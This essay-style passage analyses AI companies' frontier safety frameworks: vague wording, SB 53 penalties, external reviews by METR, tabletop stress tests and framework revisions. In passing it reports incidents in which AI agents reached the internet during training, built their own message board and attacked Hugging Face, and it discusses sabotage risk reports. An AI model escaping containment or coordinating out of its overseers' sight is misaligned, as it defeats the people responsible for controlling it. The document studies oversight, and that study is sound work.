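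Rules therefore cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply. Suppose a rule takes R days of work to write and r days to apply each time, while a standard takes S days to write and s days to apply. Over n uses, the rule is cheaper when

R + n × r < S + n × s

or, rearranged, when

n > (R − S) / (s − r)

If the rule takes 100 days to write and one day to apply each time, and the standard takes ten days to write and ten days to apply each time, the rule takes less time overall once the situation has come up more than ten times.

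A new kind of catastrophic risk may come up only once, which favours a general standard rather than a specific rule. But the steps for handling such risks are much the same every time: someone raises a concern, someone else decides whether it is serious, and the company acts or carries on. A developer can therefore write rules for the procedure even if it has to leave open what counts as dangerous.

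Standards in law also depend on a judge. For example, a court can decide whether a driver's speed was reasonable. Under most frameworks, the company that wrote the standard also applies it. Even an outside judgement would be of limited use if it came after a catastrophe.

### General clauses in three current frameworks

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research group GovAI. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to take measures such as pausing development "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate".

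This statement allows Anthropic to pause but doesn't require it to, so the company cannot breach it. Anthropic could already pause without the statement. It may still have some use inside the company, because the policy lists a few situations in which Anthropic must delay, and readers could have taken that list as complete. An employee who argues for a pause in some other situation can now point to the text.

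OpenAI's general clause is firmer. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks "exceed acceptable risk levels" unless it adds sufficient safeguards. It defines these risks as including "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". This definition is wider than the framework's four named categories, so the clause could apply to an unlisted risk if someone could have foreseen it. For internal use, the framework covers only some cases, which involve models that get around oversight.

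Google DeepMind says it continues to assess whether severe risks may arise in other domains and "will update our approach as appropriate". Until it makes such an update, these assessments need not affect any release, because the company judges models only against its listed levels. It is also unclear who would order an update. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework's governance section for leaving out who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

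| Clause | What triggers it | Who decides | What must follow | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: free to pause | Anything the company thinks warrants a pause | The company | Nothing | Nothing could |
| Anthropic: weigh overall risk against benefits in each Risk Report | The calendar, every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A published explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks | A late report, or one without the explanation |
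| OpenAI: no deployment above acceptable risk | A finding that the remaining risk is too high | OpenAI, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group | More safeguards, or no deployment | A release despite such a finding, or a missing written justification |
| Google DeepMind: look for other risk domains | A finding that another domain could cause significant or severe harm | Not specified | An update "as appropriate" | A finding that led to no change, unless the company judged that none was appropriate |

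Anthropic's duty to weigh overall risk is the easiest of these to check, because a date triggers it and no one has to admit first that something is wrong. An outsider can see whether the explanation exists, though not whether it is correct. OpenAI's clause would do more to prevent harm if the company applied it strictly, but one of the two ways to breach it would be hard to detect. Anyone with the files could see that a justification was missing, but if the company called a high risk acceptable, its records would still appear to comply.

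### "May consider" and "as appropriate"

SaferAI, a research organisation that rates companies' risk management, compared twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It found that most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development, and that executives usually make the final decision.

Small changes of wording can remove a duty. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" of certain threats. In its August version, it said only that it "may" do so, which means that staying silent about such a threat would no longer break its commitment.

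SaferAI argues that how much flexible wording matters depends on what frameworks are for. It may be appropriate if frameworks mainly help companies learn to manage risk. But if they are supposed to hold companies accountable, flexible wording is a serious problem, because outsiders cannot predict what a company will do, judge whether its plans are adequate or tell whether it kept its commitments. SaferAI concludes that current frameworks are better suited to learning, although lawmakers in California and the EU increasingly treat them as a way to hold companies accountable.

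The study covers what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI's two-week training pause in 2026 did not follow from any fixed rule in its framework, so a company with loose wording can still act firmly. Replacing every "may" with "will" would not be enough to make these clauses checkable. OpenAI's clause on deployment is already firm, but it depends on the word "acceptable", and all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms outsiders could verify.

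### The case for discretion

Precise rules can require the wrong thing. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the 2023 policy, it found that staff had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test with ones it considered better. The policy was ambiguous about whether this required a formal revision first. If it did, complying would have meant delaying a better test or using a worse one. Anthropic judged that this and its other shortfalls posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of its compliance.

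A rule can also be less precise than it looks. In version 3.0, Anthropic partly defined its threshold for automated AI research as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could take this to mean that AI systems were improving twice as fast, or that researchers had become twice as productive, which is a much lower bar if other limits slow progress. Anthropic settled on the first meaning in April 2026 and revised the threshold again in July, acknowledging that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Developers can hardly be expected to write precise rules for dangers nobody has seen if they struggle to define their own thresholds.

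These are good reasons to leave the choice of tests and the definition of danger to judgement, but much weaker reasons to be vague about who decides, by when and in what form. Anthropic was able to discover and admit that its tests were three days late only because its policy set a deadline. If the policy had called for testing "as often as appropriate", the same review would not have found the tests late.

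Anthropic also recognises that its more flexible approach has a drawback, because developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whether a developer's arguments are adequate.

### The SB 53 penalty

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The same penalty applies if the developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes certain prohibited statements (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

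Precise promises are legally riskier for a company than vague ones. If a company promises to restrict a model within 24 hours of finding a serious jailbreak and takes 30 hours, it has plainly broken its framework. If it promises to respond "as appropriate", the state would have to prove that 30 hours was inappropriate. The law allows either wording, so a cautious lawyer will prefer the vague one.

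The fine itself is probably too small to matter much. The law's framework duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A promise with a 10% chance of one breach would carry an expected fine of at most $100,000. However, SaferAI notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear, and the total could grow quickly if a court counted each model or each day separately. A lawsuit could also bring damaging publicity and force a company to hand over internal records.

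A dispute in February 2026 shows how the incentive might work. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level (OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*). Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, then alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 because the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

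OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, and called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant the requirement to apply only if the model could also act on its own for long periods. According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI also said it had no robust way to assess that ability. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards.

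The allegation was possible only because the framework attached a fairly specific duty to a specific level, and because OpenAI cautiously treated the model as High without definitive evidence. If the company had waited for that evidence, critics would have had no duty to point to. Penalties for broken promises can therefore discourage companies from treating a threshold as reached when they are unsure, even though this precaution is one of the better protections against weak tests.

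Three months later, OpenAI released the Frontier Governance Framework, its framework for SB 53. The framework describes tiers of ability but does not specify which safeguards each tier requires. It states only that OpenAI tailors them "as appropriate". The Midas Project would find it much harder to make the same complaint under that text. There is no evidence that OpenAI wrote the document in response to the dispute.

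Anthropic argued, when it published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. The law does not give that protection to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. The reviewer of Google DeepMind's framework thinks neither company needed a second document and tentatively welcomes Google DeepMind's decision not to write one. If a company had only one framework, its most ambitious promises would be legally binding, but it might make fewer of them.

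SB 53 is at most part of the reason for the vague wording, because two companies changed their frameworks before it took effect in January 2026. xAI loosened its framework in August 2025, and a month later Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubled pace from its threshold for AI research.

### What enforcement has tested

California has begun to enforce its laws against a frontier developer, but no court appears to have tested the penalty for breaking a safety framework. At the end of September 2026, the state subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, and was also monitoring whether AI companies generally were complying with Californian law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued the company in November.

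The first page of the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53's penalty section. A breach of SB 53 could still matter, because California's unfair competition law lets the state base a claim on the violation of another statute. But the state's central accusation is broader. In both the complaint and the Attorney General's Office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing, without adequate safeguards, models it knew to be dangerous.

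Unfair competition and public nuisance are standards in Kaplow's sense, and a court will decide whether OpenAI met them. They can apply to a danger that no framework lists. A company that writes a vague framework to avoid SB 53 penalties can still be sued under these older laws, and general assurances about safety may increase its legal risk if a court finds them misleading. This weakens the incentive to be vague, but only after harm or a serious scare.

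Enforcement also depends on access to records. California says it has struggled to get the facts even with subpoena powers, so an ordinary reader has little chance of checking a clause that depends on what executives privately thought of a risk.

### Fixed steps for an open-ended duty

A framework can combine a general duty covering any catastrophic risk with precise steps that specify who has to respond, how quickly and in what form. Companies already use several parts of this approach.

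The simplest way to make a catch-all clause checkable is to require a written decision by a deadline. OpenAI already records why it considers a model's risks acceptable. If its framework also set a deadline for this, failing to record a decision in time would be a breach. Publishing the reasons would let outside experts criticise them, although the company would have to leave out details that might help an attacker.

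Outside review helps check decisions that a company cannot fully publish. When Anthropic submits a Risk Report for full external review, reviewers receive it within a week of the board receiving it and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the report covers a model past its automated research threshold and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also request one.

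Anthropic also commissions a roughly yearly review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not cover the outcomes. Such a review is nearly useless for a clause like "would strongly consider pausing", which contains no procedure to check, though it would work well for a clause that specifies people, deadlines and documents.

The strongest addition is a default action, which the company must take unless it shows that the risk is low. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts about research models works this way. Without a default, a company can meet every deadline with a thin document and carry on, so it has little to lose from delay or uncertainty. Defaults are also the most disruptive addition, because they will stop some harmless work.

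### One clause rewritten

Anthropic's policy currently promises that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. A version with fixed steps could read:

1. Any employee or outside reviewer may report in writing that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, whether or not this policy lists that type of risk.
2. Within three days, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides in writing whether the activity may continue in the meantime.
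3. Within 14 days, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer sign a decision and attach their evidence. Unless they find that the risk is low, the company suspends the activity until they do.
4. The company sends the decision to its board and an outside reviewer at once, and publishes a summary of the reasons within 30 days.

The list of risks stays open-ended, but an auditor could now check most of the clause by comparing dates. A missing decision would be a breach, as would continuing an activity past day 14 without a finding of low risk. The company could still pause sooner.

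OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives a rough idea of how much this would help. If someone had filed a report on the day of the 27 June alert, the 14-day deadline would have fallen on 11 July, the day agents began breaking into Hugging Face. The three-day decision would have mattered more, because by 30 June a senior person would have had to explain in writing why agents that had built their own message board could keep running. The leaders who took over the incident a few days later did not know about the board, and they might have learned of it from a written decision. But they might still have let the test continue, and the on-call staff might not have seen the message board as a catastrophic risk worth reporting.

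The word "low" is still a matter of judgement, so the company could sign a weak decision on day 13. Outside review makes that more embarrassing but does not prevent it. Dozens of trivial reports could also take reviewers' time away from a serious one. Staff may also avoid putting worries in writing if they expect a court to read them later, and the company would then know less than it did before the clause.

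Under SB 53, every missed deadline in such a clause could count as a violation, so a company has reason to leave the clause out of its statutory framework. The law does tie the penalty to severity, and a decision made three days late should bring a much smaller penalty than one never made. California could remove most of the disadvantage by requiring the same steps from every large developer, since no company would then take on extra legal risk by promising more than its rivals. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

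## Testing the framework itself with scenarios, exercises and outside critics

A developer can stress-test its framework by inventing a crisis, working through what the text requires at each point and noting where staff would have to improvise. This can reveal gaps in the framework before a real crisis occurs, and it serves a different purpose from testing a model or a filter.

A classifier can do well in its tests while the framework around it fails. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers held up fairly well against human attackers, yet they were off for contractors for 11 months. Asking who would notice if a classifier was off might have revealed this, while more attacks on the classifiers would not have.

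Companies also use the term "stress testing" loosely. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it means third-party attacks on safeguards. Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team reviewed the argument and redactions in the company's 2025 pilot risk report. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. The standards put more emphasis than the frameworks do on whether the whole risk management system is adequate. Frameworks often promise updates, but Ziosi and colleagues argue that they should also explain how the company will ensure that the system is suitable and works.

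### Four methods

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the pre-mortem in 2007. To run one on a safety framework, the leader would ask staff to suppose that a year has passed and the company's model has caused a catastrophe, even though everyone followed the framework. Supposing that everyone complied stops people from simply blaming a rule-breaker. Each person writes down possible causes alone, so that junior staff do not just echo their managers. The group then reads out the causes and looks for a clause that should have prevented each one. If there is no such clause, the framework has a gap. A pre-mortem takes an afternoon and can turn up scenarios nobody had listed, but it does not test whether the existing clauses would work.

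Assessors can also check the framework against a fixed list of worst cases, such as stolen weights or a filter that fails unnoticed. They assume each case has happened, however unlikely it seems, and write down which clause applies, what it requires and by when. Then they assume that this protection fails too, and look for the next one.

Past disasters are useful additions to the list because the people who wrote the framework did not design them. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, used the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example. Engineers had opposed the launch but could only advise against it. The commentary proposed that four groups each have to approve a risky deployment, and argued that such a rule would have prevented the launch. It also warned that a company that was not sincere about the rule could easily ignore it.

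In a tabletop exercise, the people who would make the real decisions play out a scenario. A facilitator gives them new information at intervals, some of it incomplete or wrong. The players may use only the documents, contacts and powers they actually have. An observer records each decision, how long it took and which clause of the framework the players relied on. The exercise tests the decision-makers as well as the written framework, unlike a pre-mortem or a checklist.

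In an adversarial review, outsiders ask for evidence for the claims the framework depends on most and try to construct a case in which the company follows every rule and a catastrophe still happens. The company replies in writing, and the board receives both the critique and the reply. Alaga and colleagues recommend expert review when a company first drafts its framework and whenever it makes changes. They suggest separate audits, about once a year, to check whether staff follow the framework.

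### An invented tabletop

The following scenario is invented. A company released a model a month ago, after its tests placed the model below the threshold for biological weapons. The facilitator then gives the players five pieces of news:

- **Monday:** An outside researcher reports that a new scaffold, costing $200 to run, gets the model to help novices at a level above the threshold.
- **Tuesday:** The company's own testers reproduce about half of the effect.
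- **Friday evening:** Someone posts the scaffold on a public forum.
- **Saturday:** A group of hospitals warns that losing the model would interrupt its work.
- **Sunday:** Testers find that the company's previous model does almost as well with the same scaffold.

| Question for the players | What a typical framework offers | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the researcher's report mean that the model has crossed the threshold? | A process for judging the company's own tests | No standard of proof for outside evidence, and no deadline |
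| What happens while staff check it? | A review | No default restriction |
| Who can restrict the model on a Friday night? | A named person or group that approves releases | No deputy, and no clear power over a model already in use |
| Which safeguards must the company add? | Safeguards that it must have before release | No timetable for adding them afterwards |
| Can it go back to the previous model? | Separate assessments of each model | No rule for a discovery that affects several models |
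| Has anyone already misused the model this way? | Monitoring | No duty to search the past month's records for a newly discovered method |
| Whom must the company tell? | Legal duties to report incidents | Few duties apply if nobody has been harmed |
| When may normal service return? | Little or nothing | No test that the repaired system must pass |

The news about the previous model is the most awkward, because going back to that model is a common emergency measure and would achieve very little here.

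Suppose the players confirm the result on Thursday, convene the decision-makers on Monday and restrict biology answers on Tuesday. By then the model has been open to this misuse for eight days since the first report, and for about four since the scaffold became public. The players could replay the exercise with a rule that restricts detailed biology answers within 24 hours of a credible report, which would cut the eight days to one. They should also replay it with a report that turns out to be wrong, to see how much legitimate work the rule would interrupt.

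Real frameworks would help with some of these questions. A credible report of this kind should trigger OpenAI's duty to reassess a model's risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is clearer about which protections to build. If its models could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel biological weapon, Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. The policy's table of thresholds sets no deadline for these steps if the company discovers the ability late.

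### Europe's nuclear stress tests

The most thorough precedent followed the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut power and cooling at a Japanese nuclear plant. European regulators and the European Commission agreed on common scenarios for every nuclear power plant in the EU. Switzerland and Ukraine also took part.

The scenarios covered earthquakes, floods, loss of electrical power, loss of cooling and severe accident management. Operators had to assume that their lines of defence failed one after another, regardless of how likely that was. They looked for "cliff edges", points at which slightly worse conditions would cause a much worse outcome, and calculated how quickly staff would need to restore power or cooling to prevent fuel damage.

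Operators assessed their own plants, national regulators checked the results, and teams of experts from other countries then reviewed each national report. Regulators published the reports. In October 2012, the Commission reported that nearly all plants needed safety improvements, which it expected to cost between €10 billion and €25 billion. At four reactors in two countries, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling. The reviewers found no technical reason to close any plant.

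Critics, including Greenpeace, objected that the tests left out terrorist attacks and paid too little attention to ageing equipment and evacuation plans. Governments handled security separately and much less openly. The reviewers visited only some of the plants and relied heavily on documents that came from the operators. Some countries later missed their own deadlines for improvements.

AI developers could copy the assumption of successive failures almost unchanged. They could also copy the measurement in hours, which is easier to compare than a verdict that a framework is "adequate". A regulator could give every large developer the same tabletop exercise and publish how long each one took to restrict the model. The comparison with nuclear power is weaker for the physical analysis, because nobody can calculate how quickly a group of novices would use a model's advice to build a weapon the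 way engineers can calculate how quickly a reactor overheats.

### Bank stress tests

Bank supervisors test whether a bank would still have enough capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, after a severe recession. In 2009, American regulators applied the same two economic scenarios to the country's 19 largest banks. The harsher scenario implied losses of about $600 billion over two years. Regulators published each bank's result and told ten of the banks to raise a total of about $75 billion. The US Treasury had promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately, so regulators could publish bad results with less fear of causing a panic.

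Many economists credit the exercise with helping to restore confidence. However, its harsher scenario assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009, and the actual figure was 9.3%. The Wall Street Journal also reported that some banks had bargained down the amount they had to raise. Regulators need to discuss their findings with the banks to correct mistakes, but those discussions also let banks argue for a more lenient result.

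Europe's early tests had more serious problems. Only seven of 91 banks failed the 2010 test, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The test had assumed no losses on most of the banks' government bonds. In 2011, the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed comfortably, but three months later it could no longer borrow enough and governments had to break it up. The test measured capital and did not properly examine whether a bank could keep borrowing.

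The 2011 exercise was still informative because regulators published thousands of figures for each bank, so analysts who thought the scenario was too mild could apply a harsher one. AI companies could likewise make their tests more useful by publishing the scenario, the sequence of decisions and how long each took, leaving out only technical details that would help an attacker.

A fixed scenario also becomes less useful over time. The economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen found that the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large American mortgage companies, left the parameters of its stress test unchanged for years before the government had to take over both companies in 2008. A company that knows the scenario in advance can prepare for that one case, as an AI developer could by rehearsing a familiar tabletop exercise. Regulators could keep part of the scenario the same for comparison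 and change the rest each year without warning.

### Drills at AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both included drills in their safety frameworks, but neither appears to have published a full account of one, so outsiders cannot tell how often the drills took place or whether anyone failed. OpenAI's 2023 framework recommended safety drills at least once a year, partly to check how the company would respond under commercial pressure, but the 2025 version dropped this recommendation. Anthropic's 2024 policy promised exercises for pausing training and for responding to stolen model weights and severe jailbreaks.

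Governments have run some exercises with industry. In June 2024, America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a four-hour tabletop exercise on a cyber incident involving AI, with more than 50 experts from government and companies. It held a larger one that September, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information. These exercises tested how organisations would tell one another about an attack, which is part of the coordination problem Mengesha describes. They did not test whether a developer's framework would make the developer restrict a dangerous model.

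The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran tabletop exercises in which players took the roles of companies and governments during rapid AI progress. These exercises can suggest new worst cases, but the players were mostly exploring how the future might unfold and did not have to follow an actual framework.

Participants who know the date of a drill and have already read the scenario will respond faster than they would to a real alert on a Sunday night. An unannounced drill is a better test, though it interrupts work and may do harm if staff mistake it for a real emergency. Fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep bad results private. When the US government stress-tested banks in 2009, it promised capital to those that fell short, but AI companies have no similar promise to offset that fear.

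### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

METR's work on Anthropic's reports is the best published example of adversarial review in AI. It tests an argument that Anthropic made under its framework, which is narrower than reviewing the framework itself, but a bad argument can reveal a weak procedure.

The reviews began with the 2025 pilot, for which Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its sabotage risk report (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic edited the report further in response to the internal and external reviews. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR reviewed the sabotage report dated 11 February and a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the revised version generally presented its evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in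 places.

The review of the February 2026 Risk Report found more serious weaknesses. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined how that survey worked.

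The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%", so even if all 16 had chosen it, their answers would not have shown whether they thought the chance was 1% or 49%. The survey also included a statement that its purpose was to help rule the threshold in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

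Five employees initially gave answers that implied more risk than their colleagues' answers did. Anthropic asked these five to clarify what they meant, but did not ask the others. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

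METR also objected that the argument focused on full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up dramatically. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly for reasons outside the report. METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested this, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

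METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that took account of corrections it expected. These would make clear that one employee had not answered the key question directly, which allowed METR to drop one significant criticism and one minor one. But METR still thought that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion, and it recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording and an answer option such as "less than 1%". METR and Anthropic later disagreed about the August edition too.

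The review took about nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May. By then the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months, and Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the report nor the review covered. Reviews on this schedule can improve the next report, but they come too late to prevent the model's release.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review. It published the review without redactions, and it had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information. That would be a clear improvement, because readers cannot learn much from a set of published reviews if the company could have blocked the least favorable ones.

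In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for management to avoid scrutiny or choose a friendly critic, although the Trust is itself part of Anthropic's governance. The Trust did not request a review of the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and Mowshowitz thinks it should request one next time. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway, which shows that the company will cooperate without being asked by the Trust, but it remains unclear whether the Trust would insist on a review if management objected.

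### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

OpenAI has brought some adversarial review inside the company, modelled on the safety case, which safety-critical industries have long used (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

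According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article, the documentation has to cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another member of the team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

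The guidelines also require staff to start a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs if they discover a problem that could invalidate an existing safety case, such as a new security flaw. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

However, the person who writes the dissent report can argue against a training run but cannot stop it, much as the Challenger engineers could not stop the launch. The veto helps only if at least one senior leader agrees with the dissenter. OpenAI holds the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and any incident response, including in their performance reviews. That may offset some of the pressure to finish on time.

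The guidelines also focus on training. They would clearly have applied to the May 2026 incident, in which agents reached the internet during a training run, but less clearly to the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of finished models and a research prototype. Even if a safety case for training is sound, a later evaluation with different tools and fewer safeguards could still be dangerous.

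OpenAI promises to publish the results of investigations into serious incidents. The safety cases go to internal oversight bodies, and auditors get enough access to check them, but no promise to publish the cases or the dissent reports is reported. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it announced them, so their effect depends on what happens the first time a dissenter opposes an expensive run.

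### Whether anyone listens

Months before the July incident, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not doing enough about security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Independent researchers also found several security flaws, which OpenAI at first dismissed. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. OpenAI did not yet have dissent reports when it received these warnings. A written dissent with a compulsory reply would have made them harder to ignore, but the executives could still have given the same answer.

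Outside critics also depend on the company's cooperation. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. The next month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three urged the company not to use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or narrow what auditors can see. They deny sharing information outside the mandates of their jobs, though the letter gives only their side of the dispute. They also warned that remaining staff no longer know how freely they may talk to outside safety groups. Reviewers who can see the documents but cannot talk frankly with the people who wrote them will probably miss problems that were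 never written down.

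## Scheduled and unscheduled revision of frameworks

Stress tests and outside criticism improve a framework only if the company then revises it. Frameworks also need revision as models gain new abilities. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were mostly chat interfaces. They now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own, so a policy unchanged since 2023 would not cover many of today's dangers.

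But a company that can rewrite its framework can also rewrite the part that is about to hold up a release. A promise to add safeguards at a certain threshold then means that the company will add them unless it changes its mind first. The promise still has some force, because breaking it openly is costly. Let K be the cost to the company of keeping a promise and A the cost of amending it, in criticism, lost trust and unhappy staff. A company that considers only its own interests will keep the promise when

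K < A

Promises with a low K are therefore the least likely to be amended. K tends to rise as models become more dangerous, because more dangerous models require stronger security and longer delays. This gives companies the most reason to amend the promises that matter most. Rules about revision can help by raising A or by making a company wait before a change takes effect.

### By calendar, by trigger or at will

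A framework can require revision on fixed dates. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. Microsoft's February 2025 framework calls for a discussion every six months of how the framework might need to improve. A schedule keeps a framework from being forgotten, but AI capabilities can change a lot in a year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was 16 months old when the company first said that a model might have reached the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold.

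A trigger requires a company to revise its framework when a specified event occurs. In March 2025, Anthropic promised to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards, though version 3.4 of its framework has no such commitment. OpenAI's rule for the Critical level is a stronger trigger, because the company must halt further development until it has specified the safeguards that level needs.

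Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must assess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that a framework has become inadequate or that they are not following it. The Code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents, near misses and material changes in what a model can do. The attack on Hugging Face looks like clear grounds for an early assessment.

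Companies can also revise their frameworks at will. This is the fastest way to respond to a new danger, but also the easiest to abuse. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and no schedule required any of them.

### Who approves a change, and how much notice outsiders get

| Text | Who approves a change | When others see it | What explanation it requires |
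|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | On or before the day it takes effect | A record of the differences |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by a board committee | No notice period | None specified |
| SB 53 | The company | Within 30 days of a material change | A published justification |
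| EU Code | The company | The EU's AI Office gets access within five business days | A changelog of how and why the framework changed |

None of these texts requires anyone outside the company to approve a change, and neither company framework stops a change from applying to a model already under test. On 14 May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under the narrower standard. If loosening a rule had required 30 days' notice, Anthropic would have had to meet the broader standard at launch or wait another 22 days.

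Anthropic argued that the biological scenarios it was worried about involved many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which it thought a jailbreak was much more likely to cause than theft. This may well be right, but a notice period would have let outsiders examine the argument before the release depended on it.

SB 53 gives outsiders even less warning. A company could loosen its framework, release a model under the looser rule and publish the change up to 30 days later, as long as it did not mislead anyone about its compliance in the meantime. SB 53 also requires no justification for revisions to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because both are voluntary.

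The EU Code also limits loosening by requiring a framework to remain at least state of the art. This would be a strong protection if regulators judged the state of the art by what is technically possible, but if they judge it by what leading companies do, several companies could lower the standard together.

A better revision clause would let a company tighten a rule immediately but make it wait, say, 60 days before loosening one, and the looser rule would not apply to models already in testing. But a mistaken rule would then delay harmless models for two months, so an outside reviewer might need the power to shorten the wait.

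### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic keeps a public changelog, which makes its policy the easiest to follow over time. The last column below is a judgement about the main changes, not Anthropic's own description.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy | |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced the six-fold buffer and preset tests with a case that a model is far enough from a threshold; added an AI research threshold | Mixed |
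| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; added one for help to state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Removed more insiders from the security standard | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment; added Risk Reports and a roadmap | Looser on action, stricter on reporting |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and the freedom to pause | Little change |
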